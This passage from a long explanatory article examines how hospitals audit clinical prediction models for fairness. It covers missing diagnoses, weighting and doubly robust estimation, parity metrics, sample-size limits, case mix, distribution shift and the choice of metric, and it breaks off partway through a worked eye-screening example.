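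Testing can also distort labels in the other direction. People in affluent areas have more checkups, which inflates their recorded rates of thyroid and breast cancer. A model trained on those records could recommend even more screening for people who are already screened often.

### Estimating the missing diagnoses

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because an earlier decision determines which patients' outcomes are observed. One remedy is to give more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. If doctors test one in five patients of a certain kind, each tested patient of that kind counts as five.

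The invented example shows when this works. Suppose some people with the disease have typical symptoms and others have unusual ones. Doctors test everyone with typical symptoms, but only 60% of people with unusual symptoms in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cases, all diagnosed | 75 | 50 |
| Typical cases the model flags | 72 | 48 |
| Unusual cases | 25 | 50 |
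| Unusual cases diagnosed | 15 | 10 |
| Unusual cases the model flags | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity without weighting | 72 of 90, or 80% | 48 of 60, or 80% |
| Weight for each diagnosed unusual case | 1/0.6 | 1/0.2 |
| Sensitivity with weighting | 72 of 100, or 72% | 48 of 100, or 48% |

Weighting recovers the true figures here, but only because the records show who had unusual symptoms. Without that information, the auditor would have to give every diagnosed case in a group the same weight. The weights would cancel out, and measured sensitivity would still be 80% in both groups. And if doctors never tested anyone with unusual symptoms, there would be no diagnosed cases among those patients to weight.

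Another remedy is to predict the missing results from the patients' other data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines prediction with weighting in a "doubly robust" method. In the standard version, m is the patient's predicted chance of disease, e is the chance of being tested, and y is the test result (1 for disease, 0 for none). The estimate for each patient is:

m + (y − m)/e if the patient was tested, and m if not

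Suppose doctors test 20 of 100 similar patients at random and find two cases, so the true rate is about 10%. If the prediction m is wrongly set at 5%, the tested patients have one more case than expected (two instead of one). Dividing by the testing rate e, which is 0.2, turns that into five extra cases per 100 patients and raises the estimate to 10%. If m is correctly set at 10%, the correction is zero whatever the value of e. The estimate is therefore right if either the prediction or the testing rate is right.

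Both remedies assume that the recorded data account for every reason for testing that is also linked to the disease, which is often doubtful. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, a study from November 2026, considers models that predict acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors use the ECG and other clinical information to decide whom to test. If a patient's description of the pain affects that decision but the analyst has only the ECG, the weights will be wrong.

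The assumption is even harder to defend when the decision changes the outcome. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from a comatose patient whom they don't expect to recover. The patient dies, and nobody learns whether the prediction was right. If doctors withdraw life support sooner in one group, counting these deaths as failures to recover would make that group's chances look worse than they were.

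*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) uses a panel of 38 leading experts to estimate such patients' potential for recovery. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) also uses expert judgments and warns that withdrawal may depend on things doctors notice at the bedside but don't record. Expert estimates are probably better than treating every death as proof that recovery was impossible. But no one can check them against what would have happened if treatment had continued, and the experts may share the pessimism that led to the withdrawal.

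### Metrics that ignore the label

Another response is to assess fairness without using the recorded outcome, or label. Of the 63 metrics that Matos and colleagues catalogued, 15 do this, including demographic parity, by comparing only a model's scores or flags across groups. Matos and colleagues consider such metrics more appropriate when labels may reflect inequities, such as unequal access to care, because comparing accuracy means judging the model against the existing pattern of care.

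In the example with missing diagnoses, the model does fail demographic parity. Suppose it also flags 90 healthy people in each group. It then flags 162 people in total in group A and 138 in group B, although the disease is equally common in both. But the same records could come from a population in which doctors diagnosed every case and group B had less disease.

| | If diagnoses are missing (A / B) | If prevalence really differs (A / B) |
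|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 / 100 | 90 / 60 |
| Diagnosed | 90 / 60 | 90 / 60 |
| Flagged | 162 / 138 | 162 / 138 |
| True sensitivity | 72% / 48% | 80% / 80% |

Demographic parity fails in both columns, so an auditor can't use it to determine which one is true. If prevalence really differs, equalizing the flag rates would cause more false alarms in group B or more missed disease in group A. Matos and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

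Equalizing the flags may not help much even if diagnoses are missing. Lowering the threshold in group B until the model flags 24 more people will find undiagnosed cases only if those cases score just below the old threshold. If the model has learned to classify them as healthy, it may rank them near the bottom, and most of the new flags would go to healthy people.

Demographic parity would also have been misleading in the care-management case. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the enrollment cutoff, so the algorithm selected about 4.5% of Black patients' records and 2.8% of white patients'. An auditor who saw only these rates might have concluded that the algorithm favored Black patients, and enforcing parity would have taken places away from them. Black patients had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients, so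 a fair algorithm would have selected them even more often.

Conditional statistical parity tries to avoid this by comparing people with similar needs. If L is a measure of clinical need, the criterion is:

P(D=1 ∣ L=l, G=a) = P(D=1 ∣ L=l, G=b), for every level of need l

Matos and colleagues consider it especially relevant when legitimate factors, such as a patient's other illnesses, justify different risk estimates. It would probably have revealed the fault in the care-management algorithm. Black patients cost less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an algorithm that predicts costs will tend to give them lower scores.

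The result then depends on how the auditor measures need. If the auditor uses past spending, Black and white patients with the same spending will tend to get similar scores, and the algorithm will look fair. If the auditor uses the recorded diagnosis, L is the same as the label, so conditional parity becomes equalized odds and again gives the misleading 80% in both groups in the example with missing diagnoses. The criterion helps only if the auditor measures need with data that unequal care has affected less, such as symptoms that staff record for every patient or a blood test that everyone has.

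The most direct way to distinguish missing diagnoses from a real difference in prevalence is to test a random sample of people who have no diagnosis. In the example, testing 300 of them in each group would find about three undiagnosed cases in group A and 13 in group B if diagnoses are missing, and none in either group if prevalence really differs. The hospital could then use the results as labels for the people sampled. Random testing is practical with a blood test but hard to justify with a biopsy, which would expose many healthy people to an invasive procedure. For cancer, a hospital could instead compare how often each group's tumors are already advanced at diagnosis, though that also depends on how fast the tumors grow.

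## Do unequal results across groups or hospitals show that the model is at fault?

Suppose a hospital trusts its labels, and an audit finds that a cancer-detection model has 84% sensitivity in one group of patients and 72% in another. The model may be at fault, but the gap could also be due to chance, or the second group's cancers could be harder for any test to find. Retraining the model would help only in the first case.

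### How large a gap can arise by chance

Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the condition, so the number of those patients determines how precisely an auditor can measure it. If two groups have n(a) and n(b) such patients, and sensitivities s(a) and s(b), the 95% margin of error for the gap between them is about:

1.96 × √[s(a) × (1 − s(a)) / n(a) + s(b) × (1 − s(b)) / n(b)]

With 100 cases in each group and 80% sensitivity in both, the 95% margin of error on the difference in sensitivity is plus or minus 11 percentage points. An auditor could therefore see a gap of 8 points by chance, even if the model is equally sensitive in both groups. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 490 cases in each group, which at 5% prevalence requires almost 10,000 patients per group.

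The smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. With 1,000 cases in one group and 50 in the other, the margin of error is still about 11 points, and adding more patients to the larger group hardly reduces it. Minority groups are often very small. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* describes an example study of acute kidney injury with 511 participants, the minimum sample size under a standard calculation. About 40 of them would be Black and 13 Asian. If one in five had a kidney injury, the sensitivity for Black patients would be estimated from eight people.

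The formula fails in very small groups. The skin cancer program discussed earlier flagged all three melanomas in patients with medium-brown skin, so the formula gives a margin of zero around 100%. An exact calculation gives a range from 29% to 100%. Many auditors instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws patients at random from the data to see how much the result varies. It fails here too, because every draw from three flagged melanomas also gives 100%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns about this problem and proposes Bayesian methods for such groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in simulations of a related measure that standard intervals became more trustworthy at around 200 patients.

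Auditors who make many comparisons are also likely to find gaps that aren't real. If they make 20 independent comparisons with no true differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 gaps must be significant at the 0.25% level. This prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect.

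An audit that finds no significant gap hasn't shown that the groups fare equally well. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that the result looks the same whether there is no gap, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* proposes that auditors decide in advance how large a gap they would tolerate and call the groups comparable only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit.

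Suppose the limit on the gap in sensitivity is 10 points and the test really has 80% sensitivity in both groups. With 100 cases in each group, a 90% interval extends about 9.3 points on either side of the observed gap, so that gap would have to be under 0.7 points for the whole interval to fall within the limit. The test would pass only about one time in ten. With 300 cases in each group, it would pass about 84% of the time.

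### Early and late disease

A gap too large to be chance may come from case mix, the kinds of patients in each group. For example, a test that finds 90% of late cancers and 60% of early ones in every group will find a smaller share of all cancers in a group where a higher proportion are early.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Late cancers | 80 | 40 |
| Late cancers found | 72 | 36 |
| Early cancers | 20 | 60 |
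| Early cancers found | 12 | 36 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 72% |

This is the gap described at the start of the section. Patients with cancer at the same stage have the same chance of a correct result in either group, so the test is not biased against group B.

The hospital may still have good reason to act. Early cancers are usually the most treatable, and the test misses 24 of them in group B and 8 in group A. If a better version found 80% of early cancers, it would catch 12 more in group B and 4 more in group A, and the gap would shrink from 12 points to 4. Lowering the threshold only for group B would also narrow the gap, but it wouldn't help patients in group A with early cancer.

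Group A may need help even though the model's sensitivity is higher for it. The higher sensitivity is a sign that the group's cancers are being found late, perhaps because patients couldn't get an appointment or because doctors dismissed their symptoms. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* argues that differences in performance deserve ethical scrutiny even when they favor a disadvantaged group, although they don't all carry the same ethical weight.

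Case mix can also hide a fault. Suppose that in group C, 40% of cancers are late, and the test finds 90% of late cancers and 60% of early ones. In group D, 80% are late, and the test finds only 80% of late cancers and 40% of early ones. Sensitivity is 72% in both groups, so equal opportunity holds, but a patient in group D is more likely to get a false all-clear at either stage.

### What the best possible model would do

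In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model with no faults would perform equally well in every group. They imagine a model that always gives the true probability of the condition, given the information it uses, so no amount of extra training data could improve it. If even this model's sensitivity differs between groups, then unequal sensitivity can't prove that a real model is defective.

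The answer depends on whether the features the model uses cause the outcome or result from it. In risk prediction, the features usually cause the outcome, as when smoking and high blood pressure lead to a heart attack. In many diagnostic images, the disease causes the features, as when pneumonia produces a shadow on an X-ray. In each case, groups can differ in two basic ways.

| What differs between the groups | Calibrated in each group, if the model doesn't use group | Equal error rates, if the model doesn't use group | Calibrated in each group, if the model uses group | Equal error rates, if the model uses group |
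|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Features cause the outcome:* how common the risk factors are | Yes | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| *Features cause the outcome:* the risk for people with the same risk factors | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| *Disease causes the features:* how common the disease is | Not guaranteed | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| *Disease causes the features:* how the disease looks | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Yes | Not guaranteed |

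The statin example belongs in the top row. The score was accurate, and its sensitivity was higher in group B because more of that group's members were at 10% risk.

The best possible model is certain to equalize error rates between groups only when the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, and the model doesn't use the patient's group. For example, if pneumonia produces the same range of X-rays in both groups, any model, good or bad, that uses only the X-ray will flag the same share of pneumonia patients in each.

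Even then, equal sensitivity has a drawback. Paulus and Kent describe two groups of 100 patients, with a pneumonia prevalence of 20% in group A and 30% in group B. The groups fit this case if a shadow appears on the X-ray in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without.

| Patients without a shadow | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk of pneumonia | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Estimate if the model doesn't use group | 7.7% | 7.7% |
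| Estimate if the model uses group | 5.9% | 9.7% |

Suppose doctors order another test when the estimated risk is at least 8%. The model that doesn't use group flags only patients with a shadow, so sensitivity is 80% in both groups, but its risk estimates for patients without a shadow are wrong in both groups. The model that uses group estimates risk correctly and flags everyone in group B, which raises sensitivity there to 100% and the false positive rate from 20% to 100%. If 8% is the right threshold for another test, the second model serves group B better, although it fails both equal opportunity and equalized odds.

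Leaving a patient's group out of the model's inputs may change little if the other features reveal it. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the features hardly overlap between groups, the best model that doesn't use group behaves almost like the best model that does. This could happen with images that contain strong clues to a patient's age or sex.

The condition for equal sensitivity can easily fail, as it does with early and late cancers. The test works the same way at each stage, but cancer as a whole looks different in the two groups because one has more early disease.

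### When patients are missing from the records

So far, the records have included everyone the hospital wants the model to serve. Pfohl and colleagues also examine what happens when the records leave some of these people out. The group sizes below are invented, but the chances of entering the records come from one of their simulations.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 200 |
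| Those who enter the records | 100 (50%) | 50 (25%) |
| People without the condition | 800 | 800 |
| Those who enter the records | 640 (80%) | 640 (80%) |
| True prevalence | 20% | 20% |
| Prevalence in the records | 13.5% | 7.2% |

A model that fits these records perfectly will pass a calibration check on them, but in the full population it will underestimate risk in both groups, and by far more in group B. Unlike in the earlier case of missed diagnoses, every label here is correct. The missing people have no files, so rereading the patients' files would not reveal the problem.

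The damage depends on why people are missing from the records. If entry to the records depends only on group or on features the model uses, the best model that uses both is still correct for everyone. If entry depends only on whether a person has the condition, that model's estimates will be wrong, but people with the same score will have the same true risk in both groups. If entry depends on the condition together with group or other features, people with the same score may have different true risks in the two groups. A hospital therefore needs evidence from outside its own records, such as a population survey, to find out who is missing.

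Missing patients can also make a gap in sensitivity look smaller. Suppose half of the 60 people with early cancer in group B never reach the hospital. The test then finds 54 of the 70 cancers on record, so sensitivity appears to be 77% instead of 72%. The gap with group A falls from 12 percentage points to 7, even though 30 people with cancer in group B were never tested.

### Comparing similar patients

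Epidemiologists have long dealt with a similar problem. A town full of retired people has a higher death rate than a university town, even if people of each age are equally healthy in both. To compare the towns, researchers calculate what the rates would be if both had the same mix of ages. The weighted evaluation that Pfohl and colleagues recommend applies this idea to a model's results:

1. Choose what to control for, such as stage, the patient's features or the model's score.
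2. For each patient in the whole population, estimate the chance that someone with that stage, or those features or that score, belongs to the group in question.
3. Use this chance as the patient's weight, and calculate the metric for the whole population.
4. Subtract this weighted result from the group's actual result. A difference of zero means that the controlled factor can account for the group's result.

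Groups A and B together have 120 late cancers, a third of them in group B, and 80 early ones, three-quarters of them in group B. The test finds 108 of the late cancers and 48 of the early ones. If each cancer is weighted by group B's share of cancers at that stage, the cancers found have a total weight of 108 × 1/3 + 48 × 3/4 = 72, and all 200 cancers have a total weight of 100. The weighted sensitivity is therefore 72%, the same as group B's actual sensitivity.

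| | Actual sensitivity | Weighted to the group's mix of stages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| Group B | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Group C | 72% | 66% | +6 points |
| Group D | 72% | 78% | −6 points |

(The figures for A and B use those two groups as the population, and the figures for C and D use the other two, with 100 cancers in each group.)

Weighting explains the gap between A and B and uncovers the fault in group D that equal sensitivity had hidden.

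Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, training each model on 50,000 cases and testing it on 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. Adding the patient's group improved predictions except when the groups differed only in how common the risk factors were, or when the features already revealed the group. The better model had a higher net benefit but not always higher sensitivity, and gains in sensitivity often came with a higher false positive rate.

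The experiments also used California census data, with about 950,000 records for predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 and about 730,000 for predicting who had public health insurance. Controlling for the features explained differences between racial and ethnic groups better for income than for insurance. These weren't clinical predictions, so the experiments show that the method can distinguish between explanations, but not which explanation is most common in hospitals.

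Controlling for differences between groups can hide a fault in the model. Suppose a model was trained on few images from people over 80 and works poorly for them, and most of group B is over 80. Controlling for age would make the gap between groups disappear, even though more training images might have prevented it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that weighting doesn't necessarily separate errors due to poor fit from errors that even the best model would make. They advise auditors to report weighted results alongside unweighted ones and to use knowledge of the disease to choose what to control for.

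### Finding and helping the patients a model serves badly

One way to test whether the model is at fault is to see whether another model does better with the same information. In the income data, the estimates were miscalibrated for the smallest group, which included Native American and Pacific Islander people. Adding race and ethnicity to the model did not fix the miscalibration, but training a separate model for each group reduced it. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the group was so small.

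Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) found in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* that adding data to correct unequal results can backfire. They trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from each of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy for Black and white patients but nearly always reduced it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". Choosing hospitals with similar patients, or with more patients from the affected group, did not reliably help. Combining extra data with recalibration gave the best results. Each hospital had only 400 test patients, so some changes in small groups may be due to chance.

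A hospital can also miss the affected patients if it compares only familiar groups such as women and men. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, propose an "unfairness tree" that searches for them:

1. For each characteristic, such as age, compare where the observed events fall with where the model predicted them. For example, people under 60 might have 30% of the deaths but only 20% of the predicted deaths.
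2. Shuffle the outcomes and predictions among patients 500 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.
3. If any characteristic passes a test corrected for multiple comparisons, split the patients at the value where the difference is most marked.
4. Repeat the search within each part.

In six models that predicted death after a heart attack, the trees consistently identified age, sex, blood pressure and a measure of heart failure. Neher and Wolfson also adjust for treatment, since a model can seem to overestimate risk in a group simply because its members received an effective drug. They stress that a difference in performance isn't necessarily unfair.

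In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) used software to group chest X-rays by similarity. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 images from Stanford.

| | 17 groups from patient and image records | 15 groups found by software |
|---|---|---|
| Range of sensitivity | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |
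| Groups whose sensitivity differed significantly from other patients' | 6 | 7 |

The range is wider partly because of the method. The software used the model's own predictions to form the groups, so it could group images with high scores together, and such a group will have high sensitivity and many false alarms. In the group with 98% sensitivity, the model also flagged 98% of the patients whose hearts were normal.

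The discovered groups were most strongly related to how staff took the X-ray. Sensitivity for enlarged hearts was 59% when the beam passed through the patient from back to front and 46% when it passed from front to back, a method that makes the heart look larger. If staff use the second method more often for one group, perhaps because those patients are too ill to stand, the model will miss a larger share of that group's enlarged hearts. Some discovered groups had no recognizable common feature, so a hospital would know of a possible problem but have no clear way to fix it.

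### When fairness does not carry over to another hospital

A performance gap between groups that is small where a model was developed can be much larger where doctors use it. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model on 12,024 American cases to identify skin conditions from photographs. They measured how often the right condition was among the model's top three answers. The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the United States and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

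To find out why, they tested whether each part of the data differed between the two countries after accounting for its causes. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40. Some conditions differed in how common they were even among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed too, so correcting only for age would not have been enough.

Their second model predicted which intensive care patients would stay more than three days. The researchers trained it on patients in general units at a Boston hospital, then applied it to patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. The gap in accuracy between women and men grew from 1 to 2.7 points. The gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from among the worse served to among the better served.

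The researchers then adjusted the predictions to achieve equalized odds across age groups in the general units.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap between age groups, general units | 7 points | 0.8 points |
| Accuracy gap between age groups, cardiac units | about 7 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalized-odds gap, cardiac units | 5 points | 16 points |

The adjustment worked where the researchers made it but did harm elsewhere in the same hospital. The chest X-ray models that Yang and colleagues tested had a similar problem.

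Some changes in a model's performance between hospitals are predictable. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) applies the distinction between causes and effects to hospitals instead of groups. If features cause the outcome and only the mix of features changes, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated but its AUROC can change. If disease causes the features and only prevalence changes, sensitivity, the false positive rate and AUROC stay the same but the model loses calibration. So if a heart-risk score loses calibration or an X-ray tool loses sensitivity at a new hospital, the hospital should investigate. It should expect to recalibrate the X-ray tool.

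To test this, van Amsterdam compared 1,170 later evaluations of cardiovascular models with the original studies. As expected, changes in AUROC had about eight times as much variance for models of future outcomes as for diagnostic models. But only 16 of the evaluations involved diagnostic models, and there was no comparable information on calibration. In practice, the sensitivity of diagnostic tests also varies with prevalence, a pattern doctors call the spectrum effect. For example, a referral hospital may see both more disease and more advanced disease.

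Schrouff and colleagues advise developers to collect data early from the places where they expect doctors to use a model. They also suggest running it at a new site without letting it affect care, and updating it with local data if necessary. Small numbers limit local tests, as they do any other audit. The Colombian data, for example, included only 128 women aged 65 or over, spread across many skin conditions.

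### What an adjustment can hide

Critics of these adjustments can reply that a hospital could explain away almost any injustice by controlling for enough of its consequences. Suppose a tool has 85% sensitivity on images from new scanners and 65% on images from old ones. Among patients with the disease, 90% of group A and 30% of group B are scanned on new machines, so sensitivity is 83% in group A and 71% in group B. Controlling for the type of scanner removes the gap, but the tool still misses 12 more cases per 100 patients with the disease in group B than in group A.

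The arithmetic is the same as for early and late cancer, but here the hospital system can buy new scanners, send patients to a different clinic or train the tool on more images from old machines. No weighted result can show whether the hospital is responsible for the factor that explains the gap, because that depends on why the groups differ and who could change that factor.

*A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data* (Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues, 2026) divides a disparity into three parts to keep such causes visible. The direct part is the effect of an attribute such as race that doesn't pass through the medical record. The indirect part passes through diagnoses, drugs and test results. The remaining part comes from background factors linked to the attribute, including how often people use health care, which may reflect poor access or distrust.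 Users then decide which parts a model for a particular disease should not reproduce.

This makes the value judgment explicit, but the division depends on assumptions about what causes what. In the researchers' tests on simulated data, estimates of the direct and indirect parts had large errors when there were 500 or more features. Wrong assumptions can also go unnoticed. Roy and colleagues tested a different method for diagnosing the cause of a gap, also on simulated data. It classified all 144 cases correctly when they gave it the right features to examine, but with the wrong features it missed all 48 cases in which the model was at fault and gave no warning.

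## How should a hospital choose a metric, and who should decide?

A hospital that can tell a faulty model from chance or case mix must still decide which comparison matters for its patients. Published research gives it few examples to follow. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 studies, all of which used past records. Of the 435 that compared groups, about 80% compared a measure of performance such as sensitivity, and 31% compared how often the model flagged each group.

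Outside this specialist literature, few researchers use fairness metrics. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 45 widely cited papers on predicting cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness metric, although some compared AUROC or calibration between groups. Rountree and colleagues blame a lack of diverse data and a lack of clear advice on which metric to use.

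### Three questions and a set of grades

Matos and colleagues give the most detailed advice. They screened 820 records from 2014 to 2024 and took their 63 metrics, 19 of them made for health care, from 42 papers. Only one of the metrics, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do patients more good than harm. A diagram leads the reader to a type of metric through three questions:

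1. Are the recorded outcomes an acceptable standard? If so, compare the model's performance across groups. If they reflect unequal access to care, compare its scores or flags without using the outcomes.
2. Does the comparison concern the estimated probability or a yes-or-no flag?
3. Which kind of performance matters? For probabilities, the options are ranking, calibration and overall accuracy. For flags, they are a single rate such as sensitivity, a summary of all errors, and clinical utility.

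For a model that recommends prostate biopsies, for example, the answer to the first question is yes, because a biopsy is a reliable test for cancer. Matos and colleagues would still check whether known risk factors explain any difference between groups in how often the model recommends a biopsy. An unexplained difference could point to an overlooked risk factor or a skewed sample.

They also grade the metrics on a three-level scale. The table gives the main ones.

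| Comparison between groups | Grade | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Recommended if | A calibration comparison goes with it |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended if | There is a clear clinical reason to measure utility |
| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended if | The measure of need has the same meaning in each group |
| Calibration | Use with caution | Needs a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking |
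| Sensitivity (equal opportunity) | Use with caution | Report it with the false positive rate |
| Positive predictive value | Use with caution | Report it with the share of unflagged patients who are healthy |
| Demographic parity | Use with caution | Only if the groups have the same risk |
| Equalized odds | Inadvisable | No clear way to combine its two rates |
| Precision-recall area | Inadvisable | Favors groups with high prevalence |
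| xAUC | Inadvisable | Too little testing in medicine |
| Overall accuracy | Inadvisable | Treats all errors alike |

The reviewers based the grades on their own judgment and call for simulations and studies on real data to test them. The low grade for calibration reflects doubts about how to measure it, though Matos and colleagues consider equal calibration desirable in principle.

Their preference for AUROC suits a developer who doesn't know which threshold each hospital will use. A hospital knows its own threshold and needs the error rates there, because AUROC can hide low sensitivity, as it did for Epic's Deterioration Index in younger patients.

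### Where other guidance disagrees

The advice against equalized odds is the most surprising, because it is a standard metric in this research. Matos and colleagues object mainly to combining two gaps between groups, one in sensitivity and one in the false positive rate, into one number. Roy and colleagues, who rely on equalized odds in their own audits, use the larger gap, while another version uses the average. Suppose one tool has a 10-point gap in sensitivity and no gap in the false positive rate, and a second tool has the reverse. Both tools score 10 points by the larger gap and 5 by the average, but the first misses more disease in one group, while the second sends more of one group's healthy patients for needless tests.

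The name "equalized odds" also causes confusion. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* defines it as equal AUROC, which is a different requirement. The two groups in the simulation by Ladin and colleagues had equal AUROC but very different error rates. A hospital's policy should therefore state the metric's formula as well as its name.

Another, weaker reason the reviewers give is that equalized odds and predictive parity can't both hold when prevalence differs. That counts equally against predictive parity, which they allow with caution. The practical disagreement is also smaller than it looks from the grades, because a hospital that follows their advice to report sensitivity and the false positive rate side by side can check equalized odds from those figures.

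Guidance also differs on demographic parity. The 2025 framework *Navigating Fairness in AI-based Prediction Models* relates 27 definitions of fairness to the model's intended use, the type of decision it influences and principles of distributive justice, which concern who should get what. It lists clinical utility, AUROC, calibration and demographic parity as the most relevant measures to compare between groups in medicine. Two worked cases show that the right metric can change with the use and the ethical principle.

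Matos and colleagues accept demographic parity only if risk is the same in each group. In one of their examples, researchers built models to predict which glaucoma patients would need surgery within a year. The difference between women and men in the rate of predicted surgery was 0.134 for the model without sensitive attributes such as sex, and 0.038 for the model with them. The smaller difference is an improvement only if women and men need surgery about equally often.

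A hospital can also choose the wrong metric by following the first question in the diagram. Matos and colleagues suggest that a metric ignoring outcomes might have exposed the fault in the spending-based care-management algorithm earlier. Demographic parity would not have exposed it, because the algorithm already selected a larger share of Black patients' records. The hospital would have needed conditional statistical parity, with a measure of illness that didn't depend on spending.

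When a condition is more common in one group, *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* instead recommends choosing a metric that prevalence doesn't affect, such as equal opportunity, or adjusting for prevalence. This advice suits the pneumonia example, in which the disease looks the same in every group, but not the decision to prescribe a statin.

### Groups that the usual categories miss

Each of these procedures needs a list of groups to compare. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI and found that 90% used demographic groups, most often sex, race or ethnicity. None compared patients by disability or by how well they spoke English.

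They also reported on three tools that Stanford Health Care was considering. Between August 2024 and January 2025, Stanford's reviewers interviewed 28 people, including patients, clinicians and developers. One question was whether any patients or clinicians were more likely than others to be harmed, and the answers identified 11 such groups.

| Tool | What it does | Some of the groups identified | Concern |
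|---|---|---|---|
| LabAlert | Predicts that a repeat blood test will show no change, so the doctor can skip it | Patients on blood thinners, chemotherapy or dialysis | A patient who has just restarted blood thinners after a bleed needs several more days of tests, even if earlier results were stable |
| HeartRead | Looks for signs of an abnormally thick heart muscle in an ECG | Young Black athletes | A pattern that suggests disease in other people can be normal for them |
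| SendOff | Predicts which patients will return to the hospital within 30 days | Patients with limited English, no stable home or no insurance | Patients may not understand instructions or medicine labels written in English |

A standard audit by race, sex and age could miss most of these problems. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a breast cancer screening system, cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that was fair across race, ethnicity and age but performed worse for some kinds of image and tumor.

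The interviews mostly produced suspicions rather than measured gaps. All three tools came from one health system, so another hospital might hear different concerns. Interviews can also miss problems. One doctor expected problems for dialysis patients but could think of none for racial minorities, and only data can show whether there are any. A hospital also can't test for a gap affecting patients with limited English or unstable housing unless it reliably records those facts, and many hospitals don't. Mahamadou and colleagues recommend adding standard fields for this information.

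Weaknesses in the label can suggest further groups to compare. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* describes a Swiss model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. Its label depends partly on low blood pressure, but doctors use drugs to keep some neurological patients' blood pressure high. The label may therefore be wrong for those patients, so the developers needed to compare results by reason for admission as well as by age and sex.

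### A full choice for an eye-screening tool

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight, so clinics regularly photograph the eyes of patients with diabetes. An AI tool can read the photographs and flag patients who should see a specialist.

Roy and colleagues choose a metric by asking who reads the score, when they read it, what action follows and how much harm each error does. For sepsis alerts, they therefore compare the share of missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because a missed case can be fatal but too many alarms make staff ignore them. A hypothetical hospital could ask the same questions about its eye-screening tool, along with questions about capacity, labels and groups.

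| Question | The hospital's answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide who should see an eye specialist within three months |
| Cost of a missed case | The patient may lose some sight before the next photograph, a year later |
| Cost of a false alarm | An unnecessary visit, with eye drops that blur vision for a few hours |
| Referral capacity | 1,000 appointments, enough for everyone flagged |
| Trust in the label | High, because specialists examined all 4,000 patients in a local trial, whatever the tool reported |
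| Groups | Age, sex, ethnicity, language, insurance, and whether the patient has cataracts, which can spoil the photograph |
| Main metric | Sensitivity in each group |
| Supporting metrics | False positive rate, share of unreadable photographs, and share of flagged patients who attend the appointment |
| Minimum standard | Sensitivity of at least 85% and a false positive rate of at most 25% in every group |

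Specialists and patients at this hospital agree that finding one case is worth up to 19 unnecessary visits. By the formula used for statins, that means referring anyone with at least a 5% risk. Sensitivity is a reasonable main metric because the retinopathy is already present when the clinic takes the photograph.

Without the trial, the hospital would first have to examine a random sample of patients, because its records count anyone who has never had an eye examination as healthy.

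Matos and colleagues would rank subgroup net benefit above sensitivity. But calculating net benefit requires an estimate of how much sight the treatment saves, ideally for each group, whereas the hospital can measure sensitivity from the trial alone. The hospital meets their conditions for using sensitivity because it has a clinical reason for its threshold and also reports false positives.

The trial gave these results for patients on Medicaid and patients with other insurance. The tool flags high and medium scores.

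| | Other insurance | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Patients who need a specialist | 100 | 200 |
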